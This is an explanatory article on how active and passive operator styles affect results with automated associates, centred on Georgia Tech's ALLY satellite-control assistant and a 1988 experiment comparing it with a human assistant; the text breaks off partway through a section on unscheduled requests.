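# Active and Passive Use of Automated Assistants: How Operators' Working Styles Affect Results

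## Automated associates and what it means to use one actively or passively

An automated associate is a computer assistant that shares an operator's work of watching a system, finding its faults and changing its plans, while the operator keeps authority over the result. Engineers have built associates for fighter pilots, helicopter crews, satellite controllers and petrochemical plant staff, and a consultant or programmer who works with a language model is in a similar position. Operators use the same associate in different ways. Active operators look at the readings behind the associate's reports, think about what could go wrong next and choose which jobs to hand over, while passive operators wait for a message and act on it. Common sense favours the active style, although checking takes time and can lead an operator to overrule the associate when it is right.

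### Supervisory control

The work belongs to supervisory control, in which a person starts, watches and adjusts a process that otherwise runs automatically. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the operator with a manager who gives general directions to staff and gets summaries back.

In a nuclear power plant, for example, automatic controllers keep temperatures, pressures and flows near the values the operators have set. At start-up, the operators plan what the computer should control and instruct it. They then monitor the plant, occasionally adjusting a setting, and intervene when the automatic control is no longer adequate. Afterwards they learn from what happened and plan better. Sheridan and Hennessy treat these five steps (plan, instruct, monitor, intervene, learn) as common to all supervisory control. In an extreme emergency,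 the plant's safeguards automatically insert boron rods and inject coolant at high pressure. The operators must then take over, and they manage less threatening failures from beginning to end.

### Associates, autopilots and advisers

Suppose one of the plant's cooling loops develops a small leak and its pressure starts to fall. An automatic controller, the plant's equivalent of an autopilot, opens a valve a little further to hold the pressure at its set value. It does only this, regardless of why the pressure fell or what the operators are trying to achieve. A display that only gives advice might show that the loop is probably leaking and recommend a response, but the operators would carry out every step themselves. An associate could alert the operator to the leak while they were busy with a faulty pump, offer to isolate the loop, do so once the operator agreed, and hand the job back on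 request.

*From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) reports that designers preferred the name "associate" to "drone", "assistant" or "coach" because they wanted a highly competent machine that could start an action, or even interrupt the operator, to further goals the two shared. Such a machine needs information about the operator's current aims as well as about the plant. Its independent actions had to serve those aims and, wherever feasible, have the operator's authorisation, given either at the time or well in advance.

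The meaning of "associate" varies, though. Knee and Schryver (1989), in *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration*, sort teams of people and machines by who holds responsibility and who holds control. A consultant has neither, an assistant has full control without responsibility, and an associate is an equal partner, so person and machine must agree before either acts on a new intention. They also describe a design by Christine Mitchell, an engineer at Georgia Tech, who kept the computer subordinate. She reasoned that nobody can plan for every contingency in a complex system, so the computer cannot be its principal expert. In her design, the operator gives the computer tedious jobs in normal conditions and lower-priority jobs when the workload is high. Mitchell's sense of the word applies to the experiments on working styles, beginning with those on ALLY, a satellite-control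 associate from Georgia Tech.

### Where the idea came from

Concern about passive operators predates any working automated associate. Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, drew on experiments by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel. Other things being roughly equal, people detected a system's failures better when they controlled it by hand than when they watched an autopilot control it, though later monitoring experiments only partly support this finding. The autopilot also didn't necessarily reduce the operator's workload, since it could shift the load from making responses to perceiving and thinking.

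In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) turned such findings into a general argument. She wrote that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not automate, along with the new tasks of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Automation then erodes the abilities that these new tasks require.

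Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may set the process swinging around its target just when something is already wrong with it. Operators who controlled by hand used to come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but one who has only been watching must act quickly with little knowledge of the plant's present condition. Monitoring is also difficult, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the designers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can judge only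 whether they look acceptable. The controller that holds the pressure steady in the leaking loop also conceals the leak, perhaps until it is beyond control.

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and industrial cases, and did not measure how large these losses are. The paper's proposed remedies included practice, either in a simulator or through a short period of manual control in every shift. They also included closer collaboration between operator and computer, which automated associates were meant to provide.

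The US Air Force, however, funded associates because it thought its pilots had too much information to absorb, not too little to do. In 1985 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Pilot's Associate programme with parallel contracts of about $40 million each to Lockheed and McDonnell-Douglas. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes a network of cooperating expert systems (programs that apply stored specialist knowledge) to help the pilot manage information and control the aircraft. Two of the subsystems assessed the situation, two made plans, and an interface connected them with the pilot. By 1991 each team had completed a full mission in simulation. The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate followed. It cost nearly $80 million and ended in 1999 after a year of flight tests in a modified Apache helicopter. Its pilots could, in effect, tell it that they did not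 intend to attack and that it should stop helping them do so.

Miller and Dorneich concluded from these programmes that pilots often would not use an associate in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override it. They also warned that poorly designed automation can reduce the operator to a passive observer, so automation meant to relieve overload may bring back the problem that Bainbridge described.

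Neyland, Lizza and Merkel (1992), in *From pilot's associate to satellite controller's associate*, proposed applying the pilot's associate idea to satellite control, where Georgia Tech was already working. Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer (1999), in *GT-CATS*, recall that the university's work on modelling operators' tasks had run parallel to DARPA's, with the advantage of a much more benign setting than air combat. The researchers could build, test and revise their ideas, which probably helps explain why early evidence on working styles comes from satellite control rather than fighter cockpits.

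### Active and passive styles in three kinds of task

In monitoring, an active operator compares the associate's reports with independent readings and looks where trouble would show first, while a passive operator waits for the alarm. An active operator doesn't have to look at everything. Roth notes in *'Finishing the Interface Design'* that specialists already regard emergency monitoring as active, selective attention guided by the operator's reading of the situation. Operators may also be selective during normal operations. For *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, researchers observed eleven nuclear operators for about 88 hours and found that they actively adopted strategies to keep their workload within their limits, so an operator who leaves a gauge unread may have done so deliberately.

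In troubleshooting, the active operator forms an idea of the fault and tests the associate's diagnosis against it. If the associate diagnoses a leaking loop, for example, the operator works out which other readings a leak should have changed and checks whether they did. The passive operator supplies whatever data the associate requests and carries out the repair it names. Knee and Schryver cite a study in which technicians worked passively with an expert system, and the combined performance of technician and system suffered.

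When a plan fails, an active operator decides what the new one has to protect, compares alternatives and may work out part of it by hand, while a passive operator accepts the first plan the assistant offers.

The same person can be active in one task and passive in another. A controller who scans the displays carefully may still accept a computer's schedule unread, because she does not have the twenty minutes it would take to build her own for comparison. "Active" therefore describes what someone does in a particular task, and treating it as a character trait is risky. Delegating is also part of the active style when the operator hands over a job deliberately and considers when to take it back, rather than gradually leaving it to the machine without deciding to.

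Style also differs from trust. Trust is what a person believes about the automation, and reliance is what the person does with its output. Trust can affect reliance. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators who do not trust a system may spend much extra time checking it, whether or not their suspicion is justified. But a busy operator may rely on an associate she distrusts.

### Names for what goes wrong

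In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a programme of experiments, Skitka separates two kinds of error. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. For example, the associate misses the leak, and so does the operator. A commission error happens when people follow a wrong directive without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence. For instance, the associate identifies the wrong loop as leaking, and the operator isolates that loop although its gauges are normal.

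Automation bias is one explanation for both. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, define it as a mental shortcut in which people let an automated cue replace a watchful search through other information, as when an operator reads the message instead of the gauges. Some recent writing on AI uses the term more loosely. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, for example, applies it to any tendency to rely too much on AI systems. The narrower definition is more useful for studying working styles because it describes a behaviour that experimenters can look for.

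Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability and the stakes call for. Someone who seldom checks a nearly perfect associate on a trivial matter is therefore not complacent, even if an error slips through. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching a system instead of controlling it intervene more slowly or less well. This can also affect conscientious checkers, who may notice a problem immediately but still correct it clumsily.

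### A simple model of checking

Some arithmetic shows why an active style can either help or hurt. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let the associate err at rate *e*. The operator checks a share *c* of its outputs, catches and corrects a share *d* of the errors she checks, and wrongly overrules a share *f* of the correct outputs she checks. The associate's own errors survive at a rate of *e*(1 − *cd*). The operator adds new ones at a rate of (1 − *e*)*cf*. Together:

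final error = *e*(1 − *cd*) + (1 − *e*)*cf*

Suppose the associate is wrong 10% of the time (*e* = 0.10), and the operator checks 80% of its outputs (*c* = 0.8) and catches three-quarters of the errors she checks (*d* = 0.75). That leaves four errors per hundred outputs. If she wrongly overrules 2% of the correct outputs she checks, she adds about 1.4 errors, and the final error rate is about 5.4%. If she wrongly overrules 15% of them, she adds 10.8, and the final error rate is 14.8%, which is worse than the 10% she would get by accepting every output.

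The break-even point is where the final error equals *e*. Setting the two equal leaves (1 − *e*)*cf* = *ecd*, and dividing both sides by (1 − *e*)*c* gives

*f* = *ed* / (1 − *e*)

which is about 0.083 here. The amount of checking, *c*, has dropped out. Below the break-even point every extra check improves the result, and above it every extra check makes the result worse, so telling operators to check more is good advice only for those who judge well. Better machines also demand better judges. With an associate that errs 1% of the time and the same *d*, the break-even point falls to about 0.008, or one mistaken overruling in roughly 130 correct outputs.

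Operators can reduce the final error by choosing which outputs to check. Suppose the operator who wrongly overrules 15% has some sense of when the associate is likely to fail, and checks 80% of its wrong outputs but only 40% of its right ones. Her final error is then 9.4%, slightly better than if she accepted everything, even though she judges each case no better than before.

One of Skitka's experiments allows a rough comparison with real people. Forty students had an aid that stayed silent on 6 of 100 events in a simulated flight task and gave a wrong directive on 6 more. They knew their other instruments were always accurate. Following the aid blindly would have produced 88 correct responses. The students averaged 88.67, responding correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events on which the aid failed but incorrectly to 4.97 of the 88 on which it was right. Students without the aid averaged 83.68.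 The aid therefore helped, but the students who had it beat blind obedience by less than one event in 100. Some of their errors on the 88 events may have been slips or late responses rather than decisions to overrule the aid.

The model leaves out time and workload, although a correct decision can come too late and checking adds work. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Arye Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The model also treats all errors as equally serious, although isolating a healthy loop and missing a leak differ in seriousness. Finally, it treats *d* and *f* as fixed. If Bainbridge is right about unused skill, an operator who seldom checks this year will be worse at checking next year, and a passive style will do more harm over a career than in an afternoon's experiment.

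## How the satellite-control associate ALLY worked

ALLY was a computer assistant for the operator of a simulated NASA satellite control centre. Christine Mitchell's group at Georgia Tech built it in the late 1980s, and James Bushman, an Air Force major, wrote his doctoral dissertation on it. An operator could give ALLY nearly all of the work or almost none, which allowed very different working styles.

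### The simulated control centre

NASA's Multisatellite Operations Control Center, at Goddard Space Flight Center, passed satellite data to each mission's separate control room. GT-MSOCC, a Georgia Tech simulation, reproduced the operator's side of this work in real time. Mitchell (1989), in *Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks*, notes that the real centre was still manual and that the simulation represented a future, automated version.

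*Operator Function Modeling* (Mitchell, 1990) describes what the operator had to manage. The centre served 17 spacecraft, at most five at once, in contacts of about ten minutes each. For each contact, an automatic scheduler connected a chain of shared equipment, which might include a communication line, a telemetry computer, an application processor and a recorder. A fault anywhere along the chain showed up at its endpoints as missing or damaged data.

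For most of a session the operator watched the endpoints and the status of the equipment. When a machine failed, she had to find a free one of the same type and substitute it. Software failures were harder because the machine kept running but passed on no data, half the normal amount, or three times the normal number of errors. The operator then had to check the chain one component at a time. In an early experiment that Mitchell's 1989 report summarises, ten operators using a keyboard took 56 seconds on average to detect a hardware failure. They took more than five minutes to detect a complete loss of data flow and more than six and a half minutes for a reduced flow, by which time most of a ten-minute contact could be over.

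Other jobs interrupted the operator's monitoring. The scheduler worked from schedules up to twelve hours old, so it sometimes assigned a machine that had since failed or was busy with another spacecraft. The operator then had to find a substitute and connect the chain by hand before too much of the contact had passed. She also handled requests for unscheduled contacts. For each request, she checked that the centre would stay within its limit of five missions, looked up what equipment the spacecraft needed, searched for free pieces and answered yes or no. If the answer was yes, she configured the chain.

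She also had to release, or "deconfigure", every chain she had set up by hand. This took a single command, but it was her highest priority because no other spacecraft could use the equipment until she released it.

### A model of the operator's work

To offer help at the right moment, an assistant needs some representation of what the operator is doing. Mitchell's group represented this with the operator function model, a network of the activities a trained operator might reasonably be carrying out. The top level consists of functions, such as controlling the current missions. Each function divides into subfunctions, such as replacing failed equipment, then into tasks, such as finding a free processor, and then into single actions, such as requesting a display. Events in the controlled system start and end these activities, and several can run at once.

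For each operator state *s*, the model defines a set *N*(*s*) of activities that could sensibly come next. The operator may choose any of them, and an activity outside the set may be an error.

Its actions include thinking as well as typing, although nobody can observe thinking directly. Mitchell points out in *Task-Analytic Models of Human Operators* that an operator at a computer workstation has to call up display pages to get information, and that these requests may be the only outward sign of what she is working out. A program that records the requests can therefore use them as evidence of her thinking.

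That program, OFMspert (short for "operator function model expert system"), kept its current hypothesis about the operator on a blackboard, a shared working memory where separate parts of a program post and revise pieces of a solution. When something happened in the control centre, OFMspert posted the goals, plans and tasks it expected, based on the model. When the operator did something, it inferred her intentions by posting the action underneath and trying to connect it to one or more of the tasks.

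### One request on the blackboard

A paper by Patricia Jones, Mitchell and Kenneth Rubin, reprinted in the 1989 report, describes a short period of work in which the scheduler configures contacts for two spacecraft, PM and GEO. For each one, OFMspert posts the goal of controlling the mission, with tasks to check the data at the mission's control room, check the other endpoints and check the hardware.

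The operator now requests the main telemetry page. The simulation sends a message to OFMspert, which decodes it, queues it and identifies the type of action. This type of request can support checking the data at a control room or finding out how long a mission will last. Only the checking task is on the blackboard, once for PM and once for GEO, so OFMspert connects the request to both instances.

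Then a recorder processor, RUP2, fails. OFMspert posts a plan for replacing it with four tasks: find a replacement that is free now, find out how long the mission will last, find a replacement that nobody has scheduled for that time, and issue the replacement command. When the operator requests the same telemetry page again, OFMspert connects the request to the two data checks and now also to the task of finding out how long the mission will last. Her next request, for the schedule of a similar processor, RUP1, fits the search for an unscheduled replacement. She then asks for the schedule of a communication line, NAS5, and OFMspert can't connect this request to anything.

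OFMspert linked each action to every task it could support, assuming that the operator got as much as she could from each page. This avoided wrongly reporting that she had neglected a task, but it made the program unreliable at detecting whether she had checked the data properly. An operator who opened the telemetry page and hardly looked at it received the same credit as one who compared the figures for both missions. Bainbridge saw the same weakness in making operators keep a log.

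### Testing the inferences

The Georgia Tech group tested OFMspert's interpretations in two ways. First, an expert on the control centre went through 30 hours of logs from ten operators and decided what each action was for. Second, two operators explained their actions aloud during seven sessions, and the experimenter asked "Why?" when they forgot to. The table gives the percentage of actions for which OFMspert's interpretation matched the human one.

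| Operator's action | Match with the expert | Match with spoken intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Configure a mission | 100 | 100 |
| Deconfigure a mission | 97.1 | 100 |
| Answer a support request | 91.4 | 96.2 |
| Reconfigure after a schedule conflict | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Replace equipment | 75.3 | 94.8 |
| Request endpoint telemetry | 100 | 76.5 |
| Request main telemetry | 96.3 | 70.2 |
| Request interior telemetry | 87.1 | 84.3 |
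| Request a mission schedule | 66.7 | 85.7 |
| Request the centre's schedule | 50.3 | 75.5 |
| Request an equipment schedule | 21.8 | 90.3 |
| Request the events page | 17.7 | 53.9 |
| Request the page of pending requests | 16.7 | 33.3 |

The column labels follow the 1989 report. Mitchell's 1990 report and a short conference paper, Mitchell's *OFMspert*, swap the two tests' labels. The 1989 labels are almost certainly right, because that report also gives the raw counts for the two operators who spoke. OFMspert matched 33 of one operator's 39 requests for endpoint telemetry (84.6%) and 26 of the other's 38 (68.4%). The average of these two percentages is 76.5%, the figure in the right-hand column.

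Mitchell judged that the program's interpretations compared favourably with the human ones. That is fair for most of the commands, but the two matched badly on some of the display requests. She traced many of these mismatches to planning and browsing, which the group had left out of the model. Opening a schedule to see what might go wrong later is part of an active style, but OFMspert had no category for it. The operator may have requested NAS5's schedule for this reason.

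The gap between 21.8% and 90.3% for equipment schedules is harder to explain. The two tests used different operators, and people who must justify each request aloud may browse less than people working in silence. The second test also had only two participants, and its results depended on the experimenter's interpretation of what they said.

### From inference to assistance

At this stage, OFMspert could follow the operator's work but not do any of it. ALLY was OFMspert with the ability to issue commands. Its designers had reason to be careful about how it offered help. Mitchell (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering Models*, reports that advice-giving programs had consistently failed to improve results in a series of Georgia Tech experiments, mainly because operators did not ask for the advice or did not take it. One program that automatically recommended the next procedure irritated people so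 much in a pilot study that the researchers had to tone it down.

Mitchell also discusses the engineer David Woods's argument that when a machine presents a finished solution, the operator can only accept or reject it. If she always rejects it, the machine is useless, and if she always accepts it, she gives up the responsibility she is there to exercise. It is also unclear whether people can tell right solutions from wrong ones when they had no part in working them out. In the earlier arithmetic, such an operator may have a low *d* or a high *f*.

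ALLY's designers looked for a better arrangement in a case study of two experienced people running GT-MSOCC together. The operator in charge gave the assistant all or part of a function, depending on how busy they were. Without waiting for orders, the assistant watched for failures, started looking for their causes, reminded the operator of unfinished jobs and regularly offered to complete a function when the operator had delegated only part of it. The pair controlled the system better than a single operator did.

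### Delegating by menu

ALLY had its own screen and mouse beside the three monitors of the ordinary workstation. The screen showed the time, a set of buttons and a running transcript of ALLY's messages. A sound and a row of asterisks marked critical messages. Each button except "Interrupt" opened a menu of jobs, some small and some large. When a machine failed, "Find a Replacement" made ALLY search the schedules and report what it found, while "Replace a Failed Equipment" made it carry out the exchange as well.

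The menu for unscheduled contacts had the most levels:

| Operator's choice | What ALLY did |
|---|---|
| Show question | Repeated the request |
| Show equipment needed | Listed the equipment the spacecraft required |
| Check mission schedules | Checked the five-mission limit, now and during the contact, and whether the mission was already on the schedule |
| Check equipment schedules | Looked for free equipment of each type |
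| Determine answer | Made both checks and reported a yes or no to the operator |
| Answer question | Made both checks and sent the answer |
| Configure mission | Made both checks, sent the answer and, after a yes, connected the equipment |

ALLY did the job the operator chose and then stopped. If she chose "Answer question" and the answer was yes, someone still had to configure the mission, so ALLY offered to do it and waited for her to agree. She could click "Interrupt" at any time to stop a job, but ALLY then reported no partial results.

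This partly answers Woods's objection. An operator who wanted to stay involved could have ALLY look up the equipment and then make the decision herself, or she could ask for a recommendation and compare it with the schedules. But she was also free to choose "Configure mission" every time and read the outcome in the transcript.

### What ALLY did without instructions

ALLY continuously monitored the endpoints of every current mission. When the data looked wrong, it alerted the operator, searched the chain for the cause and named the suspected component. It replaced a component only when she instructed it to. The designers automated this part of the job because it was the operator's most mentally demanding duty. The displays presented telemetry in an awkward form, and she could not see all the information she needed at once. Unlike a person, a computer could follow several missions in parallel.

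ALLY's other automatic job was to remind the operator of system requests she seemed to have missed. These were requests to release a mission's equipment, reconfigure a scheduled mission or configure an unscheduled one. After a set time, ALLY checked whether she had given the necessary command. If she hadn't, it reminded her and offered to do the job. If she declined, it didn't remind her again, because she might have had a reason for leaving the job undone and the designers didn't want ALLY to nag.

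The reminders depended on commands, most of which OFMspert had interpreted well, so its trouble with browsing probably did little harm here. But ALLY gave each reminder only once, so an operator who declined because she was busy, and then forgot, got no second warning.

### A failed processor, from alarm to replacement

Mitchell's example of a delegated job is dealing with the failure of an application processor, AP4. The fault might first appear as a drop in the data reaching the mission's control room. ALLY would detect the drop, message the operator and begin testing the components in the chain. It would then send a second message identifying AP4 as the suspected component.

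The operator can now check AP4's telemetry herself or rely on ALLY's diagnosis. If she thinks the diagnosis is wrong, she can use "Remove a Failure" to delete AP4 from ALLY's list of suspected components. If she agrees with it, she clicks "Failure Support", selects "Find a Replacement" and picks AP4 from the list. If she had found a fault that ALLY missed, she could have chosen "Other" and entered the component.

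ALLY requests the schedules for all the application processors, finds that AP1 is available, reports this and offers to make the exchange. The operator can accept the offer or type the command herself. If she accepts, ALLY sends the command, but it updates its own record only when the simulation confirms that AP1 has taken over. If no processor had been free, ALLY would have offered to send an alert that none was available.

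When the operator uses "Replace a Failed Equipment", ALLY does not pause between the search and the exchange. This saves time in a ten-minute contact, but she cannot look at AP1's schedule before ALLY commits it.

### Where ALLY went wrong

ALLY sometimes reported a software fault in a healthy component and sometimes missed a real one. The flow of data varied randomly even when everything was working, so ALLY could mistake normal variation for a fault, or a fault for normal variation.

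A made-up example shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose a healthy component produces two errors per check on average and a faulty one produces six, with counts following a Poisson distribution. A program that reports a fault at four or more errors will raise a false alarm on about 14% of its checks of healthy components and miss about 15% of the faulty ones. Raising the threshold to five cuts false alarms to about 5% but increases misses to about 29%. ALLY's tests may have worked differently, but any test of a noisy flow involves the same trade-off.

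An operator who replaced a healthy machine because of a false alarm made a commission error, and unnecessary replacements counted against her in GT-MSOCC. If ALLY missed a fault and she had stopped watching the data, she made an omission error. Automatic monitoring therefore helped most if she kept doing some of the monitoring herself, although it was meant to relieve her of this work. Mitchell describes these errors without giving their rates, so it isn't possible to work out how good an operator's judgement had to be before checking ALLY was worthwhile.

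ALLY's other weakness was planning. To decide whether the centre could take an unscheduled contact, it had to estimate when the operator would issue the configuration command. That depended on how long it would take to find the equipment and how long she would then wait before acting. ALLY used these estimates and the length of the contact to set a fixed window, from a start time *t* to *t* + *D*. If capacity or any of the equipment was unavailable for any part of that window, ALLY concluded that the centre could not take the contact.

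A person would also consider starting at *t* + *w*, where *w* is a short delay. Suppose that five missions are running and one of them will end 20 seconds after *t*. A human operator would see that waiting 30 seconds solves the problem. ALLY would refuse the request because the centre is full at the start of the window, and it could not move the window to check a later start. ALLY also could not anticipate a conflict in the regular schedule and prepare for it.

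The opposite mistake also occurred. ALLY might correctly report that a contact was possible, but if the operator took longer to act than ALLY had allowed for, perhaps because she was checking its answer, another mission could have a claim on the equipment by the time she issued the command.

The refusals were easier to check. ALLY gave a reason for each one, and its "Mission Support" button showed when any current mission was due to end. If the reason was that the centre was full, the operator could find out with a few clicks whether it would still be full in half a minute.

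## Operators with ALLY and with a human assistant

ALLY's design let operators check its work. In 1988, Bushman ran an experiment to find out whether they would and whether checking helped, comparing the same operators' performance with ALLY and with a human assistant. In a January 1989 progress report, Mitchell called the experiment one of the first rigorous evaluations of a person and an expert system working as a team. The two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. However, operators used ALLY in quite different ways, and those who did best with it kept doing some of the work themselves.

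### Ten cadets and two assistants

The operators were ten Georgia Tech undergraduates, all cadets in the Air Force's officer training programme (ROTC). In *ALLY*, Bushman, Mitchell and colleagues (1993) describe comparing a two-person team with a team of one person and ALLY. Each cadet worked in both kinds of team, so differences in ability between cadets could not favour one assistant over the other.

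The cadets first practised running the simulated control centre without an assistant. They then trained with each assistant before the sessions that counted. Mitchell lists 24 sessions for each cadet, of about 45 minutes each and usually one a day:

| Phase | Sessions per cadet | Sessions in all | Hours in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without an assistant | 8 | 80 | 60 |
| Training with the human assistant | 3 | 30 | 22.5 |
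| Data collection with the human assistant | 4 | 40 | 30 |
| Training with ALLY | 5 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Data collection with ALLY | 4 | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 24 | 240 | 180 |

Mitchell reports a total of 240 hours of data, but 240 sessions of 45 minutes make 180 hours. She may have counted each session as an hour to include setup and questionnaires. The comparison uses 80 sessions, 40 with each assistant.

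The researchers used sixteen performance measures, including those from their group's earlier experiments. The measures covered the time to fix hardware failures and three types of software failure, the time to resolve schedule conflicts and release equipment, and the speed and accuracy of answers to unscheduled requests. The researchers also counted unnecessary replacements and schedule conflicts that the operator had caused.

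To find out how the cadets worked, the researchers examined logs of their activities and gave them a questionnaire after every session. The cadets filled in another questionnaire after their last session with each assistant, and a final one comparing the two assistants.

In a short conference paper, Mitchell describes the human assistant as well trained but does not make clear whether the same person assisted all ten cadets. If one person did, the experiment compared ALLY with a single individual, and a quicker or slower assistant might have changed the result.

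### Was the order balanced?

Mitchell lists the sessions with the human assistant first. If all the cadets followed that order, they had completed 11 sessions when data collection with the human assistant began, and 20 when it began with ALLY. The nine extra sessions would have given them almost seven more hours of practice, so ALLY might have matched the human assistant only because the cadets had become better operators.

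The usual remedy is to have half the participants start with each assistant, and Bushman may have done this. The statistical analysis included four factors: condition (which assistant the cadet had), session, subject and "group". Every cadet worked with both assistants, so "group" most naturally means the order in which they had them. But Mitchell doesn't define the term, so it isn't certain that the order was balanced.

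Even a balanced order would have given ALLY a slight advantage, because the cadets trained with it for two more sessions. The sessions that counted would have come, on average, one session later with ALLY than with the human assistant, which is probably too little to matter.

### Results

Mitchell found significant differences between the assistants on two of the sixteen measures, both in ALLY's favor. With ALLY, the cadets took less time to fix software failures that had stopped the data flow completely, and they answered more unscheduled requests correctly.

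ALLY's lead in correct answers can't have been more than one per 45-minute session. Slides the group presented at Goddard in October 1988, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Supervisory Control*, include graphs of the averages for each session, and the scale for correct answers runs only from two to three.

Accounts of the experiment differ slightly. The abstract of a NASA paper, *ALLY*, reports that operators did at least as well with ALLY as with a human associate, and better in some cases. Mitchell's 1993 chapter reports no significant differences in performance. She may have been summarising loosely, or applying a stricter standard of significance than in her 1990 report. All the accounts support the conclusion that performance was comparable.

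The cadets found ALLY more efficient and the human assistant more natural. They liked being able to choose how much help ALLY gave, but wanted more ways to hold a dialogue with it and clear up misunderstandings.

### Compared with working alone

Two assistants can be equally good without either helping much, and the experiment did not directly test how much they helped, because the cadets' sessions without an assistant were only for practice. The group's earlier experiments, summarised in Mitchell's progress report, allow a rough comparison. Ten people worked alone with the ordinary displays and a keyboard, and another ten worked alone with redesigned displays that used icons instead of rows of figures to show the flow of data.

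The table gives their average times in seconds. The last column gives the ranges of the scales on the 1988 graphs. The averages for both assistants must have fallen within these ranges.

| Job | Alone, ordinary displays | Alone, redesigned displays | With either assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 56 | 43 | 15 to 40 |
| Software failure that stopped the data | 312 | 57 | 50 to 160 |
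| Software failure that halved the data | 399 | 71 | 100 or more |
| Releasing a mission's equipment | 23 | 11 | 6 to 11 |

Both assistants seem to have saved a great deal of time on the ordinary displays, which the cadets used. Practice may explain part of the difference, since the people in the earlier experiments had only 12 sessions each. The progress report also labels the earlier failure times as times to detect the failure, while the graphs show times to compensate for it. If the labels are right, the table understates how much the assistants helped.

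For some jobs, the redesigned displays helped at least as much as an assistant did. People working alone with the icons dealt with a halved data flow in 71 seconds on average, while the cadets took 100 seconds or more with either assistant. The cadets therefore needed an assistant's help partly to read a poor display.

### How much could be chance?

Mitchell counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. Many experimenters use 5%. With sixteen tests at the 10% level, chance alone would produce an average of 16 × 0.10 = 1.6 significant results. If the tests were independent, the probability of getting two or more would be

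1 − 0.9¹⁶ − 16 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.49

Even if the two assistants had been equally good in every respect, an experiment like this would have produced two or more significant differences about half the time.

Both differences favoured ALLY, which makes luck a somewhat less likely explanation. Two or more significant results, all favouring the same assistant, would occur by chance in about 18% of such experiments. These figures are only a guide, because the measures were probably related. For example, a cadet who was tired one day would have been slow at several jobs. Related measures don't change the expected number of false positives, but they make false positives more likely to occur together.

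A common precaution against false positives is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here, that would lower the threshold from 0.10 to about 0.006, keeping the chance of even one false positive below 10%. Mitchell reports only that the two differences passed at 0.10, so it is unclear whether either would pass at 0.006.

With only ten people, the tests could also easily have missed real differences on the fourteen measures that showed no significant one. Suppose the gap between a cadet's times with the two assistants on some job had a standard deviation across cadets of 10 seconds. A simple paired test at the 10% level would have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of about 8.5 seconds, but would usually miss one of 4 seconds. The lenient threshold makes such misses less likely. It therefore strengthens the claim that the two assistants were comparable, but weakens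 the claim that ALLY was better at anything.

### Finding software failures together

The cadets' working styles made the most difference to how they dealt with software failures. According to Mitchell, several cadets developed a way of working with ALLY that let them detect these failures earlier than they or ALLY could have alone. These cadets found failures sooner and corrected a larger share of them.

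She does not describe the method, but she may have used the tests in ALLY's menus. As well as monitoring automatically, ALLY could, on request, check the endpoints of a chosen mission, test all the equipment in its chain or test a single component. An operator who noticed an odd figure could have ALLY test the suspected component immediately instead of waiting for ALLY to raise an alarm.

Simply having two monitors would also have helped. Suppose an operator working alone takes 180 seconds on average to notice a failure, and ALLY takes 90. If they search independently and each is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the first of them to notice takes 60 seconds on average:

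1 / (1/180 + 1/90) = 60

The share of failures they find also rises. If the operator alone would find 50% of the failures before the contact ended and ALLY alone would find 70%, together they would find 1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 85%.

These gains depend on the operator continuing to check the data. An operator who waits for ALLY's alarm does no better than ALLY alone, at 90 seconds and 70%. The gains also shrink if the same random variation in the data causes both the operator and ALLY to err.

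Having a second monitor doesn't explain why the cadets did better with ALLY when the data stopped, because a human assistant provides one too. ALLY probably helped more because it can follow every mission at once, whereas a person may be looking at the wrong one when a failure occurs. A complete stop is also easier to tell from normal variation than a reduced flow or a rise in errors, so ALLY's weakness at interpreting noisy data would have mattered least for this type of failure. That would fit the lack of a significant difference for the other two types, though the whole pattern could be due to chance.

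ALLY's false alarms could have led the cadets to replace healthy equipment. The measures carried over from the earlier experiments included unnecessary replacements, and Mitchell reports no significant difference on them. Perhaps the cadets recognised most of the false alarms, or the human assistant raised about as many.

### Leaving schedule conflicts to ALLY

Some cadets relied on ALLY too much for schedule conflicts. ALLY could resolve a conflict after the scheduler's error message arrived, but it could not predict one.

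A human operator who knew that a processor had failed could look through the schedule for missions due to use it and choose a substitute before a conflict arose. In the earlier experiment with the ordinary displays, people working alone took an average of 76 seconds to deal with a conflict, about an eighth of a ten-minute contact. Choosing substitutes in advance could save much of that time.

Mitchell reports that the cadets who relied on ALLY to respond to conflicts did not use their own ability to plan. The cadets who performed best with ALLY anticipated conflicts and planned for them instead of depending only on ALLY.

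The cadets who relied on ALLY may have carefully checked every substitute it proposed and found nothing wrong, because its response to the message was often good. But they missed the chance to act before the message, and checking ALLY's output would not have revealed that. For this job, an active style meant noticing which part of the work ALLY wasn't doing.

An operator could also delegate conflicts to ALLY without giving up planning. She could look ahead herself and, once she knew she would need a free processor, have ALLY search for one with its "Find a Free Equipment" command. The command worked for any type of equipment and any length of time she chose.

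### Checking answers to unscheduled requests

The cadets answered more unscheduled requests correctly with ALLY's help, even though ALLY was known to handle these requests badly because it could not consider a short delay.

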